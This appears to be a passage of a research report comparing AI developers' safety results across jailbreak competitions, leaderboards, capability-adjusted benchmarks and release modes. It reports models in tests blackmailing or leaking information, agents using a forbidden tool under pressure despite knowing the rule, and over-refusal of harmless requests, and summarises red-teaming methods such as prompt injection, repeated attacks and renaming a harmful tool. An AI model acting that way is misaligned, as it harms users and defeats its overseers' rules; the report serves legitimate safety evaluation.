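An R squared of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, which is at least as strong as many of the links between safety climate and injuries that psychologists take seriously. If the comparison included all 22 models in the competition, the data would be consistent with anything from no correlation to one of about 0.65. These results make it unlikely that capability explains most of the differences in robustness, but it could still have a moderate effect. They also concern attacks on agents, so they don't directly explain the times in biology.

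### A public competition and long conversations

Gray Swan organised the competition and AISI hosted it, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the targets. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents between 8 March and 6 April 2025. They attacked the 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by trying to make an agent disclose another patient's medical record. More than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3.4 percent.

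Every model failed at least once in each of the four categories of forbidden behaviour. Attack success rates ranged from 1.5 to 6.7 percent across models on the organisers' main measure. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust, even the small and fairly old Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku's result is some evidence that a model's developer is a better predictor of its robustness than its size or ability.

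The differences between models shrank with repeated attempts. On a set of the most effective attacks, a single attempt succeeded between 20 and 60 percent of the time depending on the model, but after ten attempts nearly all the attacks had worked on every model. A ranking based on single attempts may therefore be a poor guide to how long a model would resist a persistent attacker. Many attacks also worked on models from several developers, so those models shared some weaknesses. The ranking is also out of date, since Anthropic's models came just behind Google's for prompt injection in the later Gray Swan tracker that iAfrica reported.

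In May, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, published the full results of the Cisco tests described earlier.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate, single prompts | Attack success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.2% | 88.3% |
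| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Amazon's model changes rank between the two tests, while the other four models in the table stay in the same order. That order matches the leaderboard's, where Claude and GPT models also held up better than Gemini and Grok. Three groups of testers using different methods have now ranked Anthropic's models at or near the top.

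The ranking of models within a company is less stable. In conversations, OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.4 did about twice as badly as the much smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (24.7 against 12.2 percent). A single score for OpenAI would depend on which model the tester picked, just as xAI's depends on whether reasoning is turned on.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models need extra protection. Its two tests also measure something broader than FAR.AI's. In single-prompt tests, models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A developer might allow some of this on purpose, since a novelist may want characters who swear, and this would look like a weak safeguard in the score. Conley and Chang tested models without the extra filters a finished product may have, and they used Cisco's existing success and failure labels without rechecking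 them.

The conversation results are not precise enough to justify reporting them with decimals. The attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, fewer than a hundred per model, and several attempts in one conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. This imprecision is far too small to explain the gap between 11 and 73 percent, but it may explain most of the differences among the Claude models.

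### A draft scale for rating jailbreaks

FAR.AI, AISI and Cisco each count successes differently, and counting successes gives equal weight to a jailbreak that yields a dangerous weapon design and one that yields something a search engine would find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework covers only cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

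The framework gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
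| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The final rating, from low to critical, combines severity (capability gain and scope) with likelihood (ease of deployment and discovery). Capability gain counts most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating, because a jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new poses little threat, however easy it is to find.

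FAR.AI's leaderboard most closely measures how easy jailbreaks are to discover. It also gives some indication of their scope, since a jailbreak must work on most requests in a domain to count. It doesn't measure capability gain, so a developer whose models have many universal jailbreaks could in principle argue that none of them gives attackers much they couldn't get elsewhere.

That argument would be an awkward defence of the developer's safety culture, because the framework's baseline includes other AI models. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less from jailbreaking other companies' models, so the ratings of those jailbreaks should fall. This makes sense for a security team deciding which weakness to fix first, but an outsider comparing companies would see a developer's record improve because a rival was careless. The baseline also changes over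 time, so a 0 in 2026 won't mean the same as a 0 in 2028.

The companies writing the scale would also be subject to it. Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity framework when it re-released Claude Fable 5 after temporarily withdrawing it. Tom's Hardware calls the Forum's version "strikingly similar", though it could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

### Do the gaps reflect investment?

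FAR.AI and Davies both attribute the differences between developers mainly to how much work each developer has put in. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states this most strongly: "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced a multilayered system with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, so both had more than a year to improve them. Davies credits targeted investment in separate filters and in training for robustness.

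None of them reports how much money or staff time any developer put into safeguards. They infer the effort from the kind of safeguards a company has and from when its models improved. AISI can judge this better than most, because Davies's team worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix weaknesses and could see some of the work. But that collaboration complicates the comparison, because some of the effort that made those companies' models robust was AISI's.

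The best evidence for the claim comes from differences within a single model, where the company, budget and general ability are the same. FAR.AI recorded how often each developer's system blocked a plain harmful request before the model began to answer. The table shows the average blocking rate across the two kinds of request, next to the second estimate of the cost of a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
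|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 | 1% |
| Biological | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 | 88% |

Google's system blocked nearly every request about biological weapons but almost none in the other four domains. Random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in each of those four domains but none in biology. Google therefore knows how to build a working filter, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why it has none for chemistry.

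Blocking requests before they reach the model is only part of a system's defense. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked 1 percent of chemical requests at that stage, yet no chemical attack met the threshold for success, so training or later filters must have stopped the attacks. Grok 4.5's system blocked 39 percent of chemical requests, but chemistry was its easiest domain to break, so a filter that stops plain requests may be easy to evade.

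Some domains are also harder to protect than others. AISI notes that misuse with few legitimate counterparts is easier to block without hindering useful work. Few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, whereas programmers ask about security flaws every day. Anthropic's system blocked every request in all five domains, including cyber, and OpenAI's blocked most of the cyber requests, so strict protection is possible there. But all 360 of FAR.AI's requests were harmful, so the test could not detect over-refusal. A crude filter that rejected every question about computer security would have scored as well as a precise one. Part of what FAR.AI and Davies call investment may therefore be a willingness to turn away legitimate customers, which mainly means losing revenue rather than spending engineering time.

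The tests also can't separate effort from skill. A company that assigned fifty people to safeguards and managed them badly could get the same score as one that assigned five. Some of the skill can be copied, though, since FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard entirely from methods that several developers already use in their products. Under the standard, no known or easily found combination of the 67 techniques should reliably get practical help with these weapons or attacks from a model. Any large developer that still fails the standard has either not tried to copy those methods or not succeeded.

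Targeted work on safeguards, by the company or with outside help, probably explains much of the difference between these four developers. It is much harder to infer why a company did that work, because different motives would produce the same filters. Anthropic and OpenAI may have wanted to prevent mass deaths, but governments were also asking for robust safeguards, and a public failure could have lost them customers.

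The concentration on biology is similarly ambiguous. A company might well start there because it ranked the dangers by how many people they could kill, or because it protected whatever outsiders tested most closely, since biological misuse has had more attention than most other domains. Timm and colleagues chose biological weapons and cyberattacks partly because developers had already put the most effort into protecting against them, so even this leaderboard provides little evidence about harms that nobody expected to be tested.

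Google's lack of a chemical filter could also have more than one explanation. Its staff may have assessed the risk, decided that Gemini 3.1 Pro added little to what a chemist could already find, and judged that a filter would block too many students. Or they may have planned a filter and dropped it to meet a launch date. Only the first would be compatible with a strong safety culture, but the attack success rate would be the same in both cases. An outsider would need the company's risk assessment or an account from someone involved in the decision to tell which happened.

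## Separating safety scores from general capability

General capability is the easiest of the rival explanations to check, because testers can measure a model's capability alongside its safety. If the two sets of scores are strongly correlated, a ranking of developers by safety may be little more than a ranking by capability. Researchers can then remove the part of each safety score that capability predicts and see whether the rest still differs between developers. The variation in scores that remains after this adjustment ranges from almost none on some safety tests to a good deal on others.

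### Safety tests that followed ability

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the first broad study of the problem, *Safetywashing* (2024). In it, Ren, Basart and colleagues gave 26 chat models twelve general ability tests, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models.

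That one combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the grid, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the rest. Each model's value on this combination was its capabilities score. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues ran the same models on tests that other researchers had presented as measures of safety, and scored each test so that higher meant safer. They then compared how each test ranked the models with how the models ranked on general ability, using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They treated any correlation below 0.4 as low. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

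| Safety test | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite the jailbreak | −0.31 |
| TAP (jailbreaks written by another model) | Refusing despite the jailbreak | −0.43 |
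| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Roughly half of the tests largely tracked capability. The paper's title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. A company could do this with any of the first three tests in the table by training a bigger model.

How strongly a safety score correlated with general capability sometimes depended on the scoring rule. Calibration, for example, is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as the model gets more accurate.

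Judging developers' safety cultures by ETHICS scores would mostly rank them by how much computing power they used for training. WMDP has the opposite problem, because a model that knows a lot of biology is rated less safe unless its developer has deliberately removed the dangerous part. Jailbreak tests did better on this count, since more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. But a low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with it.

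### Adjusting a correlation for capability

Suppose that a researcher had a culture rating, a safety score and a capability score for each of many developers. The partial correlation between culture and safety is the correlation that remains after removing what capability predicts about each of them:

adjusted r = (r_cs − r_ck × r_sk) / √((1 − r_ck²) × (1 − r_sk²))

Here r_cs is the correlation between culture and safety, r_ck the one between culture and capability, and r_sk the one between safety and capability. In an invented example, culture and safety correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with capability at 0.6:

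- top of the fraction: 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.14
- bottom of the fraction: √(0.64 × 0.64) = 0.64
- adjusted r: 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22

Safety culture and model safety share 25 percent of their variation before the adjustment for general capability and about 5 percent afterwards. A study would need roughly 160 developers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small.

Adjusting for capability can also strengthen the correlation between culture and safety. Suppose safety correlated with capability at −0.3, as resistance to human-written jailbreaks did in 2024, and culture still correlated with capability at 0.6. A raw correlation of 0.2 between culture and safety would then rise to 0.5 after adjustment, because differences in capability had been masking most of the relationship.

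Adjusting for capability, like adjusting for safety spending, can remove part of the effect of culture, for instance if a strong safety culture helps a company recruit the researchers who build more capable models. The adjustment can also remove too little, because capability tests may miss important abilities, such as tool use, that still affect the adjusted safety score.

Nobody has culture ratings to put into the formula, but researchers can still adjust the safety scores for general capability and test whether what remains depends on which company made the model. This dependence is the developer effect.

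### An audit of agent-safety tests

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), a preprint by five independent researchers, is the most detailed attempt to separate safety scores from capability. The researchers first asked whether one safety test for AI agents could stand in for another for ranking models. They ran the tests' official code on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on 500 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the 198 science questions of GPQA.

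Three of the safety tests covered most of the models. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify which of 571 records of agents at work show unsafe behavior. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection through tool output. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks that take several steps. Eighteen models completed all three tests. The table shows seven of them, with 1 as the safest possible score.

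| Model | Developer | R-Judge: harmless records recognised as harmless | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | Anthropic | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | OpenAI | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
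| Mistral-Large | Mistral | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 on AgentHarm and last on this R-Judge measure. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence, because the main score depends on how much of the harmful task an agent finishes. An agent that tries and fails can get the same score as one that refuses. AgentHarm also records refusals, but doesn't count them in this score. The small model produced usable output on only 116 of InjecAgent's 300 items, so its resistance there could be from 12 to 74 percent, depending on how one counts the rest.

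The three tests disagree because they measure different things, and Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in any of them. Random variation in the questions doesn't explain the disagreement. When they split each test in half, the models ranked in almost the same order on both halves.

Early on, with only seven models, the R-Judge measure and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models cautious enough to refuse harmful tasks also raise false alarms about harmless ones. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The team drew random sets of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Leaving out a single developer from the full set gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

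A correlation of −0.64 among seven models was never statistically significant, which would have required a magnitude of about 0.79. But it had a plausible explanation, and a smaller study might have stopped there. FAR.AI's leaderboard has four companies and Cisco's tests had five, so patterns across companies in such data deserve at least as much suspicion.

As with calibration, the scoring rule affected how closely R-Judge scores tracked general ability. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to spotting unsafe records and clearing harmless ones, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. The measure in the table, which counts only the harmless records, correlated at 0.16. The official score had the highest correlation, at 0.76, even though a model that always answered "unsafe" would outscore five of the real models on it.

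Wang and colleagues next adjusted the scores for capability, using ranks instead of raw numbers, and compared them with a separate jailbreak test of 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak templates. After adjustment, AgentHarm scores correlated with the jailbreak test at 0.72. The margin of error is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled the developers, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement is unsurprising. The correlation is still good evidence that adjusted scores of this kind contain more than noise. The adjusted R-Judge and InjecAgent scores had no clear relation to the jailbreak test (−0.11 and 0.21).

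### The developer effect after adjustment

The team then enlarged the panel to 41 models from 12 developers and gave the new models two of the tests, the jailbreak test and a misalignment test. The misalignment test puts a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and the score is how often it does so in 100 decisions. In the original panel, Mistral-Large did so in 85 percent of decisions and o3-mini in 1 percent.

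Capability had no stable relationship with safety on either test. On the misalignment test, the correlation was −0.44 among the first 21 models and −0.16 among 40. On the jailbreak test, it rose from +0.08 to +0.34, close to the modest link that AISI found in its competition. Chance could explain either change. *Safetywashing* found a negative correlation for jailbreaks. The later figure here may be positive because by 2026 some of the developers with the most capable models had put a lot of work into safeguards. If so, adjusting safety scores for capability removes some of the effect of that work.

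Wang and colleagues measured the developer effect using 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each. They removed the part of each model's safety rank that capability predicted, then calculated how much of the remaining variation was between developers rather than among models from the same developer. The share was 51 percent for misalignment and 67 percent for jailbreaks.

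Those shares overstate how much developers differ, because even random groups differ somewhat. If 33 models were split at random into seven groups, about 19 percent of the variation would lie between the groups on average. Epsilon squared (ε²) corrects for this. It is about 0 when developers differ no more than random groups would, and 1 when all the variation lies between developers. Wang and colleagues report 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks.

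Their appendix gives these values next to the raw shares but doesn't print the formula. The usual correction is

ε² = 1 − (1 − share) × (n − 1) / (n − k)

with n = 33 models and k = 7 developers. Applied to the printed shares, it gives 0.39 and 0.60, slightly more than the published values. The likeliest reason is that the published figures come from a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the leftover scores again before comparing the groups. The difference is too small to change the interpretation.

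Three models with similar capability scores had very different safety scores on the misalignment test: o3-mini scored 0.99, xAI's Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

These figures describe only the 33 models in the comparison. Wang and colleagues didn't draw them at random from a larger population of developers, so the figures can't be used to estimate how big the effect would be among other companies. They also don't include a significance level. The usual way to get one would be to shuffle the developers' names among the models and see how often a gap this large appeared by chance, but that would treat the models as 33 independent pieces of evidence. Models from one company often share data, code and training methods, so for a question about companies the sample size is closer to seven.

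The team recalculated the effect, leaving out one developer at a time. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks. Without Anthropic, whose models had nearly perfect scores, it was 0.27 for misalignment and 0.54 for jailbreaks. So no single company produces the whole effect, but the study has other weaknesses. The team ran each test only once per model, used a capability measure that covers knowledge but not skill as an agent, and planned the later stages after seeing earlier results.

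The relationship between capability and safety may also differ between companies. Among OpenAI's eight models and Anthropic's five, the more capable ones were safer on both tests, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.71. At Google, Meta and Mistral, the more capable ones were less safe on both. Those three companies had only four models each, and four models fall into exactly reversed order by chance once in 24 times, so the contrast could easily be an accident. If the contrast is real, a single adjustment for all developers is too crude, and it would be more interesting to know whether a company's safeguards keep up as its models improve.

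*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between MMLU accuracy and the success of attacks, so stronger performance went with greater safety. When it removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. General ability therefore doesn't seem to explain why a model is easier to attack in one language than in another. But removing each model's average also removes the differences between models, which a comparison of developers depends on.

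The developer effect is better read as a rough upper limit on the influence of safety culture than as an estimate of it. If 57 percent of the adjusted variation in jailbreak resistance is associated with the developer, a stable company trait such as culture could explain up to about that much in this sample. But budget, product purpose, release mode and home market are also company traits, and any of them could explain it instead.

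### Willingness under pressure

Another approach is to design a test on which capability hardly matters. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish an agent that won't do a task from one that can't. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure willingness alone by giving every model the means to do harm.

In each scenario, an agent has a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always fails with an error message that attributes the failure to the underlying system, so the agent can finish only by using the forbidden tool. That tool needs no inputs, so even a weak model can use it easily. Up to twelve messages then gradually increase the pressure, for example with nearer deadlines, growing financial losses or more senior people asking for results.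 The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources), each with six kinds of pressure. Sehwag and colleagues ran it on twelve models, eight of which appear below.

| Model | Developer | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, forbidden tool renamed |
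|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Alibaba | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Alibaba | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

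The models knew the rule they were breaking. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time.

Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looks as safe as Claude Sonnet 4, but under full pressure it breaks the rule more than six times as often as Claude does. Such pressure loosely resembles the conflicts that test an organisation's safety culture, but here the model faces the conflict, not the company. A developer that trained its agents to give up on a task rather than break a rule would score well, whether it did so because it cared about safety or because corporate customers wanted obedient agents.

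Safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from propensity. With twelve models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.6. LMArena is also an imperfect measure of ability, since its ratings correlated at 0.62 with the capabilities score in *Safetywashing*. The test's design is therefore better evidence than the correlation that ability matters little.

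Under full pressure, OpenAI's four models used the forbidden tool in an average of 26 percent of scenarios and Google's three in 75 percent, which suggests that the developer makes a difference. But models from the same developer also varied widely. OpenAI's ranged from 10.5 to 46.1 percent and Alibaba's two from 22.9 to 75.2 percent, so a tester who picked one model per company could get very different results depending on which models they picked.

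The last column of the table is more worrying for anyone using these scores. It shows what happened when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless name, such as one about "direct log access" instead of one about forcing a privilege escalation. The tool did the same thing, and the warning about its consequences stayed in the instructions. o4-mini's score nearly quadrupled, and the gap between the OpenAI and Google averages shrank from 49 points to 26, so almost half of the apparent difference in willingness depended on an alarming word in the tool's name.

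### Eight tests and at least two abilities

Many published comparisons average several safety tests into one score, which makes sense only if the tests measure roughly the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) checked whether eight widely used tests do, using 192 models.

Item response theory comes from human examinations. It treats a test-taker's ability as something to infer from the pattern of right and wrong answers, given that some questions are harder or more revealing than others. The version in this study is

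P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just below the difficulty level from those just above. A question that nearly every model passes reveals little about any of them, and a raw percentage ignores this.

The team estimated each model's ability separately on each test. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could produce the observed correlations. One trait explained only 47 percent of the variation, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent.

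The three traits were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness covers most of the tests of harmful requests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose scores correlated at 0.89. It also covers OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, but in reverse. Models that refused more harmful requests scored lower on OR-Bench-Hard because they also refused more harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but overlapped considerably with contextual harm (0.65).

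Not every statistical criterion favoured three traits, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are "at least two". They named the traits themselves, based on which tests went together. The truthfulness trait may also largely reflect general ability, since it rests partly on TruthfulQA, where scores closely tracked capability in Ren and colleagues' 2024 study. However, that study used a multiple-choice version of the test, while the newer one scored written answers.

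A plain average of the eight tests therefore mixes scores that can move in opposite directions. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.10. Among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, it was −0.18 using the published scores. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three measured strictness, raised it to 0.78. A developer that made its model refuse more of everything would gain on the first two published scores and lose on the third. The overall average could still go up, because the suite has more tests of harmful requests than of over-refusal.

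Other comparisons have the same difficulty. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored models in ten domains, and average scores ranged from 52.4 percent for Cohere's Command R to 86.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. No provider led in every domain, and none of the six best models gave safe answers most of the time on privacy and impersonation. *ELBench* (2026), a set of education tests for AI models, found six models with indistinguishable overall scores whose safety scores differed by up to 19.5 points. Chinese general-purpose models led the safety module and the three American ones were near the bottom, the reverse of what one would expect from most jailbreak tests.

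### Which scores are usable

Resistance to jailbreaks is the best candidate for an outcome criterion so far. Its relation to capability has been weak or moderate in every study, it shows the largest developer effect, and it agrees with a second test of harmful compliance after adjustment. Researchers should report over-refusal next to it, because a model can score high just by being strict.

Tests of misaligned behaviour can be used, but with more care. They come closer to testing the conflicts that matter for safety culture, and the developer effect remains after adjusting for general capability. However, results change with the choice of models and even with the name of a tool. Testing several models per developer and several wordings of each scenario would help. Researchers using AgentHarm should report refusals, which it records separately, as well as the main score.

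Tests of moral knowledge, truthfulness and user preference are poor choices even after adjusting for capability. When a score has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, capability accounts for about two thirds of the score's variation, and much of the remaining third may be measurement error. WMDP is a poor choice for the same reason, except for checking whether a developer deliberately removed dangerous knowledge.

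Adjusting for capability doesn't fix a single overall safety score. Capability raises some of the score's components and lowers others, so the total may barely correlate with capability even when most of the components are badly confounded by it. A researcher who reported that correlation, as Ren and colleagues advise, would then find nothing wrong. Whoever builds the score also decides how much credit a model gets for refusing to give a bomb recipe and how much it loses for refusing to give a chemistry lesson, and different weights may put another company first. If a study found that culture predicted the overall score, readers couldn't tell whether developers with strong cultures made models that were harder to misuse, more truthful or just more likely to refuse.

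## How product purpose and release mode change a safety score

Comparing models from the same developer helps show how much of the developer effect could come from the way a company releases them. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer the same or nearly the same model in several forms, so differences in score between those forms can't come from differences in culture.

### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026, and describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5, but when its filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. The user gets a notice when this happens. Mythos 5 doesn't have the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

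Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model. One test asked the model to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic didn't report cyber results for Fable 5.1 because its filters fired so consistently that it performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8. A safety test that counted each working attack as a failure would therefore rank Mythos 5.1 near the bottom and Fable 5.1 much higher.

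FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 reflects the filters at least as much as the model. The same attacks on Mythos 5 might have produced very different results in cybersecurity.

Even without the filters, the score depends on where testers access the model. With the production filters off in both cases, Anthropic sent its models harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, first through the API with no further instructions and then on claude.ai, its chat site, where the company puts a system prompt (a block of standing instructions) before every conversation.

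| Model | Harmful requests: safe answers, API | Harmful requests: safe answers, claude.ai | Harmless requests: refused, API | Harmless requests: refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

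Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by only 0.15 points on the API, well within the margin of error, as expected if they are the same model. Fable 5.1 ranks last on the API but nearly ties for first on claude.ai. Its rate of harmful answers is 5.33 percent on the API and 0.47 percent on claude.ai, and the main difference between the two is the system prompt. It gives about one and a half times as many harmful answers as Opus 5 on the API, but a third as many on claude.ai.

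Both sets of figures reflect Anthropic's decisions. The company could build the same caution into the model, but it leaves business customers to write their own system prompts and encourages them to add safeguards. Anthropic would score lower in a ranking based only on the API because it leaves some safeguards to customers, but a ranking based on claude.ai would not show how the model behaves when customers don't add them.

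The strictness of Fable's filters is also ambiguous evidence of safety culture. Anthropic explains that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, and accepted overly broad safeguards to do so. Blocking most biology questions takes less time than building a filter that can tell dangerous questions from a student's. The filters protected the public, but they also let the company launch earlier than it could have with more precise ones. A high score for strict filters is therefore poor evidence that a developer delayed a launch.

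### OpenAI's three levels of cyber access

OpenAI's Daybreak programme is for approved security workers. Its Blue tier removes the cyber filters from general models, and its Red tier provides models that have had separate training for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the share of advanced cyber requests, such as getting around a login, that each version completed.

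| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses these requests. OpenAI had to train a different model to get the compliance it wanted, whereas Anthropic mainly had to relax its filters. The test can't show how much OpenAI's filters matter elsewhere, because OpenAI designed it to measure how much the Cyber model reduces refusals. But a tester given only the last version would report that OpenAI's model helps with almost any attack, the opposite of what a tester given only the first version would report.

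OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features at first, and that OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue. The public version will review code and fix flaws, but according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw can be attacked. Without its production safeguards, the same model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build such exploits.

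OpenAI's own jailbreak tests measure yet another version, the main model without the filters that protect it in use, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59 percent. Yet Sol is one of the two models for which FAR.AI, testing with filters on, found no universal jailbreak. Accurate reports on the same product can therefore differ widely. These two don't contradict each other, because the attacks were different and OpenAI wrote its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models.

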